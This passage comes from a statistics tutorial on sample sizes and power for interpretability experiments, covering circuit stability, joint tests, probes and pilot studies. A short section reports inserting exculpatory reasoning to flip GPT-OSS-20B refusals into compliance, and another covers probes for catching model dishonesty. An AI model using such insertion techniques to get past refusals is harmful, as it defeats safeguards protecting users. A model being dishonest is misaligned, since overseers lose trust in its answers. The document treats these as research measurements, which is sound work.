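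Bootstrapping can identify these doubtful edges if the interval is calculated correctly. Nikankin and colleagues found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2, on a task about names, had scores that were positive in some of ten samples and negative in others. To filter out unstable edges, they resampled the data ten times, took the standard deviation of an edge's ten average scores and divided it by √10. But the standard deviation of bootstrap averages is already the standard error, so their intervals are about three times too narrow. With a cut-off at zero, more than half of the edges with no effect would pass the filter. The filter did improve their circuits on the validation sets, so it may still be useful for roughly ranking edges.

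Changing the settings of the analysis can also change the circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) searched for a circuit with 25 combinations of settings. Only 2.5% of the edges appeared every time, and 73% appeared in fewer than half of the searches. Edges that always appeared had on average about 70 times as much influence as those that appeared only once, which is consistent with weak edges causing most of the instability.

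Using more inputs doesn't resolve disagreements between circuits found with different settings. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 10 edges with one combination of settings and 28 edges with another. The circuits shared only three edges, yet their error rates were 20% and 19%. We would expect this if several different circuits could explain the behavior equally well (non-identifiability), although neither circuit matches the model very closely.

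Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated some of these causes. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and found that scoring edges more accurately made the circuits at least as similar as the standard method did, and often more so, which means part of the instability comes from the standard method's approximation. But when they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about matching verbs to nouns, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits were much alike within each group but shared almost no edges across groups, so adding prompts from both would give a more precise average of two different circuits.

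## Detecting small shifts spread over many dimensions

Correcting for the number of tests makes each test stricter, which makes an effect harder to detect when politeness shifts many directions slightly and none by much. A researcher who only wants to know whether polite and blunt prompts have different activations can instead combine all the directions in one joint test. If the directions are independent, this can cut the sample from 1,571 prompts per set to a few dozen or fewer. The reduction is smaller in real models, because their activations vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

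### How small shifts add up

Suppose the two sets differ by 0.1 standard deviations along each of p independent directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between their means is

distance = √(p × 0.1²) = 0.1√p

If two groups of activations differ in mean by 0.1 standard deviations in each of d uncorrelated directions, the distance between their means is 0.1√d standard deviations, which is 1.0 for 100 directions and 3.2 for 1,000. If the researcher knew the line through the two means, projecting every activation onto it would give an effect of that size, and a handful of prompts would be enough to detect it. Usually nobody knows the line, so a joint test measures the squared distance over all directions at once.

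With n prompts per set, the difference in each direction has a standard error of √(2/n). The researcher divides each observed difference by this standard error, squares the results and adds them up:

Q = (n/2) × (sum of the p squared differences)

If the means are equal, each term averages 1, and Q follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. A shift of 0.1 in every direction raises the average of Q by

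λ = (n/2) × p × 0.1² = np/200

Q then follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality λ. For 40 directions, the 5% threshold is 55.8, and Q exceeds it in 80% of studies if λ is 27.6. The study therefore needs 200 × 27.6 / 40 = 138 prompts per set.

| Independent directions | Distance between means | Per group, joint test | Per group, if the line through the means were known |
|---|---|---|---|
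| 1 | 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 251 | 105 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 138 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 82 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 24 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 6.40 | 12 | 1 |

The signal in Q grows in proportion to p, while its noise grows only with √p. For large p, the required sample size is therefore about 703/√p per group.

These figures assume that the activations are normally distributed, with variances and correlations that are the same in both sets and known exactly. Under those conditions, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) shows that no test can guarantee more power against every difference of a given size. The shifts don't have to be equal. Only the sum of their squares matters, so forty shifts of 0.1 count as much as one shift of 0.63.

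The joint test has low power when only a few directions shift. If only one of 4,096 directions shifts by 0.1, the joint test needs about 46,000 prompts per set because the other 4,095 directions add only noise. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction need about 5,400. The joint test does better when all 4,096 directions shift. With 12 prompts per set, it has 80% power, while the separate tests have only an 8% chance of detecting any shift.

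### How many dimensions the activations really have

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, but they are correlated. If all of them were copies of one another, each would shift by 0.1, and yet the study would still need 1,570 prompts per set. The useful count is the effective dimension, which researchers usually estimate with the participation ratio. They find the principal components of the activations, take the variance λᵢ along each one, and compute

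participation ratio = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of rank, which is the number of directions with any variance. The ratio can never exceed the rank.

The ratio determines the sample size fairly directly. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, derive the power of a test based on the plain squared distance between means, without rescaling any direction. If the sets differ by 0.1 standard deviations along every principal component, their formula becomes

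power ≈ Φ(−1.645 + 0.01 × n × √(participation ratio) / 2.83)

which gives 703/√(participation ratio) prompts per set for 80% power. The participation ratio has taken the place of p. The approximation is too optimistic when the ratio is low: for 15 equal directions it gives 182 prompts per set, compared with 251 from the chi-squared distribution.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the ratio in four models while studying how they refuse harmful requests. It used 240 texts per model, or 128 for GPT-OSS-20B. The decision token is a control token at the end of the prompt, at which the study reads the model's decision to refuse.

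| Model | Decision token | Last token of the request | Average over the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | not measured | not measured |

If each effective dimension shifted by 0.1, a joint test would need roughly 250 to 360 prompts per set at the decision token and 80 to 180 within the request. That is far more than the 12 needed with 4,096 independent directions, but far fewer than the 1,571 needed to detect the same shift in a single direction.

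A small sample lowers the measured ratio, because n texts can vary along at most n − 1 directions. For normally distributed activations, the estimate of 1/ratio is too high by about 1/n. With 240 texts, correcting for this would raise the ratio at the decision token only from 14.7 to about 15.7, but would raise the ratio at the last token of the request in Llama-3.1-8B from 97.3 to about 164. Reblitz-Richardson also shuffled each coordinate of the activations separately across texts, which keeps the coordinates' variances but destroys their correlations. The ratios at the decision token were only 4% to 8% of those in the shuffled data, so the sample size does not alone explain the low values.

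The participation ratio also depends on the units of each coordinate. In another set of measurements, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the participation ratios were 1.0 and 1.5. After Reblitz-Richardson divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation, the ratios rose to 39 and 89.

Rescaling of this kind can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose 100 independent directions each have a standard deviation of 1 and shift by 0.1, and one other direction has a standard deviation of 10 and doesn't shift. A test on the plain squared distance needs about 770 prompts per set, because the one noisy direction contributes most of the noise in the sum. After rescaling, the test needs 82 per set.

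The ratio varies so much across layers and models that a pilot should measure it on the activations the experiment will use. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports final-layer ratios from 1.2 in GPT-2 medium to 113 in the much smaller Pythia-70m. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 19 at the final layer but 1.02 at a middle one.

A low effective dimension also makes unrelated directions look similar. On OLMo at the decision token, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations and measured how much of each lay within a three-dimensional "moral" subspace. The 95th percentile was 0.56, where 1 is complete overlap. Directions for moral content, which should have overlapped strongly, scored only 0.40 to 0.47. A low score at this token therefore can't show that a direction is unrelated to morality.

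### Choosing a joint test

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the covariance (the table of variances and correlations) from the same prompts. The classical joint test, Hotelling's T², does this and then uses the inverse of the estimate to rescale the difference between the means:

T² = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (difference in means)ᵀ × (pooled covariance)⁻¹ × (difference in means)

In one dimension, Hotelling's T² statistic is the square of the ordinary t-statistic. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that the covariance matrix becomes very hard to estimate in many dimensions, because with p dimensions it has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 8.4 million entries.

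The test requires n₁ + n₂ to be greater than p + 1, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). With too few prompts, the sample has no variance in some directions, so rescaling would mean dividing by zero and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Using all 4,096 coordinates would take at least 2,049 prompts per set.

Even when the test can be computed, it can have low power. Kim and colleagues show that it matches the ideal test if p is a vanishing fraction of the sample size, and cite earlier work showing that it loses power if p is a sizeable fraction. For 40 directions with shifts of 0.1, it needs about 153 prompts per set, slightly more than the 138 needed if the covariance were known. For 1,000 directions, it needs about 506 instead of 24. One could first reduce the activations to 40 principal components, but this discards any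 shift outside them. The components must be computed from other prompts, or from all the prompts without using their labels.

Distance tests don't need the inverse covariance matrix. The squared distance between two sample means is positive even when the population means are equal. With 12 prompts per set and 4,096 independent directions of unit variance, noise alone adds 683 to it on average, while a true shift of 0.1 per direction adds only 41. Chen and Qin remove this bias by leaving out the products of each activation with itself. Their statistic works for any p and averages zero when the means are equal. Its standard deviation in this example is about 15, so the 41 from the true shift is about 2.7 standard deviations above zero.

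The significance threshold for this squared-distance test assumes that no small set of directions dominates the variance, which is doubtful with a participation ratio near 10. A permutation test, which recalculates the squared distance after each shuffle of the labels, gives a safer threshold.

Kernel tests also compare pairs of activations, but with a similarity function that the researcher chooses. The best known, maximum mean discrepancy, tests whether activations from the same set are more alike than activations from different sets. With a suitable function, it can detect a difference in spread or shape as well as in the mean. If politeness made activations more variable without changing their mean, Hotelling's test would be unsuitable, but a kernel test might work. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, object that researchers have to choose the function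 by hand and that the result has no natural units.

"Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests" recommends training a classifier on part of the data and testing whether its accuracy on the rest is better than chance. In experiments comparing research papers from different fields and photographs of different facial expressions, the classifier test detected the difference in at least 99.7% of trials, and the standard kernel test did so in 88% to 100%. Both needed only 138 to 394 test examples, so these differences were much larger than the small shifts discussed here.

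### Testing whether a probe beats chance

A probe is a classifier, so testing its accuracy is a joint test too. The researcher must measure that accuracy on prompts that were not used to train the probe. A linear probe can almost always perfectly separate 40 activations in 4,096 dimensions, whatever labels the researcher gives them, so 100% accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence of a difference.

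If the sets don't differ and each is half of the held-out data, every answer is in effect a coin toss. Accuracy on N prompts then averages 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√N. A shift of 0.1 along a known direction allows an accuracy of 52% at best, and the number of prompts needed to distinguish this from 50% is

N = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

A t-test on the projections needs 3,142 prompts in total. The accuracy test uses the same direction, but for small effects it needs π/2, or 1.57, times as many prompts because it counts only right and wrong answers and ignores how far each projection lies from the threshold. A prompt just above the threshold counts as much as one three standard deviations above it.

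| True accuracy | Held-out prompts, testing accuracy | Held-out prompts, t-test on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,142 |
| 55% | 783 | 500 |
| 60% | 194 | 126 |
| 90% | 12 | 8 |

The last column assumes equal sets and normally distributed scores. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also note that right-or-wrong scoring has high variance and suggest replacing it with a graded measure. A simple way to do this is to fix the probe, compute its score before applying σ on every held-out prompt, and run a t-test on the scores.

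These numbers exclude the prompts used to train the classifier. Kim and colleagues count both training and test examples. For weak differences in many dimensions and a linear classifier that knows the covariance, they find that splitting the data evenly between training and testing gives the most power. With that split, the accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many examples as the ideal joint test. For 100 directions with shifts of 0.1, this would raise the requirement from 82 prompts per set to roughly 145. Kim and colleagues recommend a test designed for the expected difference when data are scarce, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and nobody can specify the difference beforehand.

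In cross-validation, the folds share training data, so their errors are not independent and the coin-toss calculation no longer holds. The researcher can instead use a permutation test, repeating the whole procedure, including training and any choice of layer or settings, after each shuffle of the labels. Shuffling only the final test labels would not account for the possibility that the chosen settings scored well by chance.

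### Learning a direction and testing it

Finding a direction and showing that it separates the sets can take very different numbers of prompts. Suppose the researcher estimates a direction by subtracting the mean of m blunt prompts from the mean of m polite ones, and the activations vary equally in p independent directions. If D is the true distance between the means, the estimate contains noise with a squared length of about 2p/m, so

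cosine similarity with the true direction ≈ D / √(D² + 2p/m)

The effect size along the learned direction is D times this similarity. For 40 effective dimensions, the table shows how many prompts are needed to learn a direction with a similarity of 0.71, and then how many new prompts are needed to test it.

| Difference between the sets | D | Per group, to learn the direction | Per group, to test it |
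|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in total | 0.1 | 8,000 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 in each dimension | 0.63 | 200 | 79 |
| A large difference | 3.0 | 9 | 4 |

In the running example, 1,571 prompts per set were enough because the researcher already knew the direction. Learning it from data would have taken more prompts than the test itself.

A test can work with an inaccurate direction if the total difference is large. With 1,000 independent dimensions and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each, 20 prompts per set give a learned direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is only 0.30 (an angle of about 72 degrees). But the total difference, D, is 3.16, so the learned direction still separates new prompts by 0.95 standard deviations, and 18 more prompts per set are enough to test for that separation. The learned direction is still mostly noise, though, which makes it unreliable for interpretation or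 steering.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) considers a developer who has caught a model misbehaving only a few times but has thousands of examples of normal behaviour. Probes on Gemma-2-9b were trained to detect spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were trained to detect dishonesty, meaning answers that contradicted knowledge the model had shown. The researchers used 1 to 10 positive examples and, for comparison, 50 to 150, with either an equal number of negative examples or all those available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

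They measured the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. They also measured recall, here the share of positives that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Gain from using all the negatives | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
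| Dishonesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The gains are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUC in the same comparison, so they may be somewhat overstated. On text messages, which the spam probes were not trained on, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered recall by 0.031.

Extra negatives help, as expected from the arithmetic of unequal groups, but for a direction based on the difference in means they are equivalent to at most a doubling of the positives. A trained probe can also use negatives to learn which directions vary a lot in ordinary text and discount them.

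Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with this generated spam raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance declined with 10 or 20 times as many positives, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Larger models tended to need fewer positives.

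The results are encouraging for concepts that a model already represents clearly. The researchers acknowledge that spam is an easy one, and they kept only emails that the model could classify correctly, so D in the table above was probably large. The results aren't evidence that a handful of examples could reveal a shift of 0.1.

A developer with three known cases also couldn't check the probe as the researchers did, on a balanced test set with plenty of held-out positives. If the developer trained the probe on other examples and it caught all three cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still run from 29% to 100%. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because normal behaviour is plentiful.

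### What a joint result leaves open

A significant joint test shows that the two sets of activations differ somewhere. It doesn't identify the directions responsible, and these may have nothing to do with politeness. Small confounds add up across dimensions just as real effects do. If a difference in prompt length shifted 4,096 independent directions by 0.02 each, the test would have 80% power with 282 prompts per set, whereas detecting the same shift in a single direction would take about 39,000. Matching the prompts closely is therefore even more important for a joint test than for a single projection. (A comparison with randomized networks would show whether the difference depends on training.)

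To locate the difference, the researcher can test directions or layers separately on new prompts, correcting for multiple tests, or check which ones the probe relies on. But a direction that separates the sets may have no influence on the model's output. In GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the final layer's variance. Quemy added small vectors of equal length to the final activations and measured the change in the next-token probability distribution in nats. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

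Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar case, in which patching the highest-variance direction in a set of directions for moral content transferred only about 1% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on the model's moral judgement. These estimates come from 23 pairs of prompts and have no error bars. Testing whether the model uses a difference takes steering or patching, and the number of prompts needed depends on how much the intervention's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

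## Planning a study of a small effect, from pilot to decision

The number of examples an experiment needs depends on how much the measurement varies, which researchers seldom know before they start. A pilot study can measure this variation. In the running example, the researcher can then work out which differences the experiment could detect at each feasible sample size, and decide whether to run it, change it or drop it.

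### The claim and the smallest effect that matters

Suppose the claim is that polite wording raises the projection, on average, for the kinds of questions people ask an assistant. The independent unit is then the question. The researcher draws questions at random from a collection of real ones and writes a blunt and a polite version of each. The layer, token position and direction come from earlier work on other prompts, so the researcher runs only one test, at the 0.05 level.

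The researcher also needs a smallest effect of interest. In the earlier example of a monitor that flags extreme projections, a shift of 0.1 made the monitor flag about 38% more polite prompts than blunt ones. If that is about the smallest increase worth correcting, 0.1 is the target effect size, whatever the true difference is.

Choosing such a target usually involves some judgement. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* aimed to detect a 25% fall in persuasiveness, which the researchers converted to a d of 0.15 using the mean and standard deviation from a pilot. They admit that they have no scientific justification for the target, but they explain where it came from, so a reader who cares about a 10% fall can see that the study was too small to detect one.

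### How far off a pilot's variance can be

The researcher writes 20 pairs, runs them and finds that the within-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.45. By the one-group formula, detecting a mean difference of 0.1 takes 7.85 × 0.45² / 0.1², or 159 pairs. But the 0.45 is itself an estimate. Lakens gives the standard confidence interval for a variance, which assumes that the values follow a bell curve:

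from (n − 1)s² / χ²(upper) to (n − 1)s² / χ²(lower)

Here s is the pilot's standard deviation, and the two χ² values cut off 2.5% at each end of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 pairs, these values are 32.9 and 8.9, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.34 and 0.66, and the study could need between 92 and 339 pairs.

| Pairs in the pilot | True SD, as a multiple of the estimate (95% interval) | Pairs needed, if the pilot's SD is 0.45 |
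|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 75 to 530 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 92 to 339 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 111 to 247 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 123 to 215 |
| 200 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 132 to 195 |

If the researcher collects 159 pairs and the true standard deviation is 0.66, the power is 48% instead of 80%. The researcher can guard against this by planning with a standard deviation higher than the estimate. For a pilot of 20, multiplying the number of pairs by 1.39 gives enough pairs for the true variance in 80% of pilots. Here that is about 220 pairs.

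The researcher can also run an internal pilot, which means setting a provisional sample size, re-estimating the standard deviation partway through, and adjusting the final sample size. The pairs already collected still count towards the final analysis. Lakens notes that this has no practical effect on the false-positive rate as long as the re-estimate ignores which condition is which. To help with this, the script can print the standard deviation and hide the mean.

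### Why the pilot's effect size should not set the sample size

The pilot's mean difference is too imprecise to use in the sample-size formula. With 20 pairs, its standard error is 0.45/√20, or 0.10, as large as the effect itself. If the true difference is 0.1, about one pilot in six will give an estimate with the wrong sign. Another pilot might give an estimate of 0.3, which would lead to a sample size of only 18 pairs, with roughly 15% power to detect the true effect.

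Overestimates and underestimates from pilots don't cancel out, because researchers tend to abandon a study when the pilot implies a sample too large to collect. Suppose a researcher goes ahead only if the calculated sample size is 200 pairs or fewer. If the true difference is 0.1, a little over half of pilots will lead to a main study, and those studies will have an average power of about 45%.

*Memory Canonicalization* shows why it is hard to choose a sample size from a pilot. Its pilot used 172 items and could detect a difference of 0.033. The paper estimates that 10 to 15 times as many items are needed, assuming that the true difference equals the observed one of 0.009. However, the 95% interval ran from −0.014 to 0.033. If the true difference is 0.033, 172 items were about enough, but if it is zero, no number of items would be enough.

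Published effects also tend to be too large, because significant results are more likely to be published. In an example from Lakens, a follow-up to a three-group comparison would need 17 people per group if the reported effect were taken at face value, but 73 per group after a correction that assumes only significant results are published. Another approach is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the published effect. Lakens considers both approaches more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

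### Run, redesign or stop

The researcher can now calculate the minimum detectable effect for each feasible number of pairs, using the pilot's standard deviation and both ends of its interval.

| Pairs | If the SD is 0.34 | If the SD is 0.45 | If the SD is 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.178 | 0.261 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.185 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.131 |
| 400 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

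With 400 pairs, the study can detect a difference of 0.1 even if the pilot badly underestimated the noise, so the researcher can go ahead. With 200, the researcher should probably start and check the standard deviation again halfway. If only 50 pairs are available, the study is unlikely to detect a difference of 0.1, and the researcher should look for a less noisy design or work on another question.

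When the planned analysis is more complicated than a t-test, the entries in such a table should come from simulations of that analysis. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* did not use power formulas because its observations fell into only 12 clusters, and formulas that assume independence would have greatly overstated the power.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, lists a minimum detectable effect for each of its paired comparisons. With 100 pairs it is 0.28, or about 0.5 after correction for multiple tests. Changing a respondent's education had an effect of 0.59, but changing the gender had an effect of only 0.12, which the paper recommends treating as evidence of direction only. With 100 pairs, however, a standardized difference of 0.12 is 1.2 standard errors from zero, so even the direction is uncertain.

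### Where the cost lies

Running a prompt through a model once is usually cheap. A study becomes expensive when it needs people's time, looks for a behaviour that rarely occurs, or uses a method that needs many runs per prompt. The table compares several designs using invented but plausible prices. For these estimates, a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and handles 20 forward passes a second, with one pass for each prompt and one for each generated token. A person costs $30 an hour and takes five minutes to write a matched pair, 30 seconds to label a question as polite or blunt, and a minute to rate a 200-token reply.

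| Design | Examples | Forward passes | Computing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched questions that already have labels | 3,142 questions | 3,142 | $0.09 | $0 |
| Unmatched questions, labelled by hand | 3,142 questions | 3,142 | $0.09 | $786 |
| Matched pairs, written by hand | 161 pairs | 322 | $0.01 | $403 |
| The same pairs, with exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small | 161 pairs | 10.5 million | $291 | $403 |
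| Human ratings of replies, to detect 55% against 50% | 3,130 replies | 626,000 | $17 | $1,565 |

The first three designs all have 80% power to detect a shift of 0.1 in the projection. Matching cuts the number of questions by a factor of ten but costs far more than using unmatched questions that already have labels. The main reason to pay for matching is that polite and blunt questions in an existing collection probably also differ in topic and length. The pairs would cost about $40 if another language model wrote the polite versions and a person spent 30 seconds checking each, but one model's rewrites may all use similar wording.

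Exact patching requires a lot of computing because, as Méloux and colleagues explain, it takes two forward passes for every edge and every input, so they limited their exact calculations to GPT-2 small. Studying rare behaviours can require even more. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 1,000, finding the 785 examples needed to detect an effect of 0.1 means generating 785,000 conversations. At 200 tokens each, the computing alone would cost about $4,400, and someone would still have to identify the right conversations.

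Large samples are feasible when a program can produce the input pairs and score the answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used between 766 and 2,500 pairs in the final stage of testing each concept. The smallest biases it detected were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

### Power tables before compute

Reblitz-Richardson makes this kind of calculation a rule for interpretability experiments. Before starting a large run, the researcher should build a table of minimum detectable effects using variances from earlier runs. This requires no new model runs if the earlier ones saved a value for every prompt, so he recommends saving these values by default. If no feasible number of prompts would be enough to detect the effect, the problem is the measurement, and a larger run would be wasted.

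One study of refusal used 23 pairs of matched requests, patching activations from one request in a pair into the other and measuring the change in refusal. This sample size gave a minimum detectable effect of 0.0238. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the full patch changed refusal by −0.083, more than three times this limit. A patch restricted to a three-dimensional "moral" subspace changed it by −0.028, and a patch of three random dimensions changed it by −0.0005.

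The 23 pairs were plenty for the full patch and barely enough for the restricted one. If the limit is the usual 2.8 standard errors, the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across pairs. Detecting an effect half as large as the limit would have taken about 92 pairs, and detecting a standardized effect of 0.1, a change of about 0.004, would have taken 785.

In an earlier version with 11 pairs, one patch exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another did not. Reblitz-Richardson mistakenly took this as evidence that refusal depended on features outside the moral subspace. Two effects can fall on opposite sides of a limit and still be nearly equal. With 23 pairs, he compared the effects directly and concluded only that the restricted patch transferred less of the effect than the full one. An observed effect can also be significant when it is smaller than the minimum detectable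 effect. With 23 pairs, a change of about 0.017 would have been enough.

He later added 19 pairs. The companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports how much of the full effect on refusal a restricted patch could transfer. That share levelled off at 0.28 in the original pairs, 0.19 in the new ones and 0.25 in all 42. One secondary comparison was still inconclusive with 42 pairs, as the power table had predicted before the run.

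### When no number of prompts would help

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same patch sometimes raised refusal and sometimes lowered it, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.31. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to measure the restricted patch's effect as a share of the full patch's effect, and to compare this share for refusal with the share for the model's moral judgement. The 95% interval for that comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and the power table showed that a larger run with any feasible number of pairs would not narrow it enough.

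The ratio was hard to estimate because its denominator, the effect of the full patch, was almost zero. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so a patch that added harmful content could hardly raise refusal further. If the full patch's true effect were 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96,000 pairs, whereas 23 pairs gave about the same relative precision in OLMo-3. If the true effect were exactly zero, the ratio would be undefined regardless of sample size.

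To check that the patch worked, Reblitz-Richardson looked at its effect on judgement, which was consistent. He then patched in the opposite direction, removing harmful content, because refusal had plenty of room to fall. This gave consistent changes of −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, where he had first measured, the change was only −0.014, which he attributes to the model's answer already being fixed by that layer.

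Outcomes can also be too close to the bottom of their range. OLMo-3 refused at most about 17% of requests with harmful intent, even the most severe, so *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* used Llama and GPT-OSS for one comparison that needed more variation. A pilot should therefore record the outcome's baseline level as well as how much it varies. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a series of requests of increasing severity, including some that the model refuses about half the time.

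### More power from the same examples

A stronger intervention gives a larger effect, but not always more power. If doubling a steering vector doubles its effect on every prompt, the standard deviation of the effects doubles too, and the paired effect size stays the same. Power increases only if some of the noise doesn't grow with the effect. Suppose a vector has an average effect of 0.2, which varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, and randomly sampled replies add noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Detecting the effect takes 157 prompts. Doubling the vector reduces this to 63, while removing the sampling noise without doubling the vector reduces it to 32. Doubling also means the result applies to the stronger vector, which may push activations outside their normal range.

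A continuous measurement usually needs fewer examples than a yes-or-no outcome, particularly if "yes" is rare. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold, which happens on 5% of blunt prompts. Increasing the quantity by 0.1 standard deviations raises the rate to 6.1%. Detecting that change takes about 6,500 prompts per set, compared with 1,571 if the researcher measures the quantity itself.

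A continuous measurement has to track the same thing as the yes-or-no outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson first tried to turn refusals into compliance by inserting exculpatory reasoning before the model's reply, and succeeded in 0 of 7 cases. With a graded series of insertions, the strongest version worked in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when he repeated the test. The projection onto the refusal direction also moved steadily towards compliance, but projections onto about one in five random directions moved just as far, so he kept only the yes-or-no result.

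Lakens lists some purely statistical options. If only one direction would support the claim, a one-sided test needs about 21% fewer examples, but it can't be used to declare an effect in the other direction. A higher significance level may also make sense when someone has to decide with limited data. With 50 examples per group and an effect of 0.5, a test at the usual α of 0.05 has 70% power, so a missed effect is six times as likely as a false positive. Setting α to 0.149 makes the two errors equally likely. This is reasonable for deciding which of two steering vectors to develop further, but a poor basis for announcing a discovery.

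### Adding data after looking

Running more prompts and testing again when a result just misses significance raises the false-positive rate, just as testing several layers does. If there is no effect, testing at the 0.05 level after each of two equal batches gives a false positive in 8.3% of studies. With five batches the rate is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. Doubling the sample only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20 still raises the rate to about 6.8%.

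The psychologist who gave the school-lunch example nevertheless advises interpretability researchers to collect more data when p is between 0.01 and 0.05, and to aim for p below 0.001. He is right that p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are weak evidence. Only 26% of significant results fall in that range when a study has 80% power, but more than three quarters do when the true effect is 0.1 and each set has 20 prompts.

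The advice is safe if a researcher extends only results that are already significant and still requires significance at the end. The false positive rate then can't exceed 5%, because any false positive must also have passed the first test. Requiring p below 0.001 at every look is safe for any starting result, up to 50 looks, since 50 × 0.001 is 0.05, but it takes a sample about 2.2 times as large to get the same power as a 0.05 threshold. The false positive rate can rise above 5% if someone extends a study because p was 0.08 and then stops at 0.04.

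A planned sequential design lets the researcher test the data several times while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In the simplest version, the researcher tests twice, after half the data and at the end, with a p-value threshold of 0.029 each time. For the running example, this raises the maximum sample size from 159 pairs to 177. If the true difference is 0.1, the study stops early nearly half the time and uses 136 pairs on average. If the difference is 0.2, it uses about 90. If there is no difference, it uses about 174, unless the researcher also plans to stop when an effect as large as 0.1 has become implausible.

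Lakens recommends sequential designs, which can stop early, when the effect might be much larger than the smallest one of interest. Stopping early saves meaningful work when someone writes the pairs by hand, but hardly matters for 3,142 existing questions that cost nine cents to run. For existing questions like these, it is simpler to collect a large fixed sample or to test a promising result on entirely new questions. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the study stops when the estimate happens to be high, so the final estimate needs a correction.

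### Planning for precision

Higgs and Amrhein (2025), in *Giving less power to statistical power*, argue that researchers rely on power calculations too readily. Power describes how often a test would give a significant result over many hypothetical repetitions of a study. A study with "80% power" has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true effect is exactly the assumed one and the statistical model is correct. The calculation also reduces the outcome to whether the test rejects a hypothesis, usually that the effect is exactly zero. Software makes it easy to calculate power without considering these limitations.

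One suggestion is to start with a "quantitative backdrop", a number line on which the researchers mark in advance which effects would matter and which would not, with a grey area between. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure by at least 10 units might be clinically useful, one that lowers it by less than 6 not useful, and anything between unclear. The study should then be large enough to give an interval no wider than 4 units, so that the interval can't include both useful and useless effects.

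For a mean with standard deviation s, the number of examples needed for an interval of ± a margin is

n = (1.96 × s / margin)²

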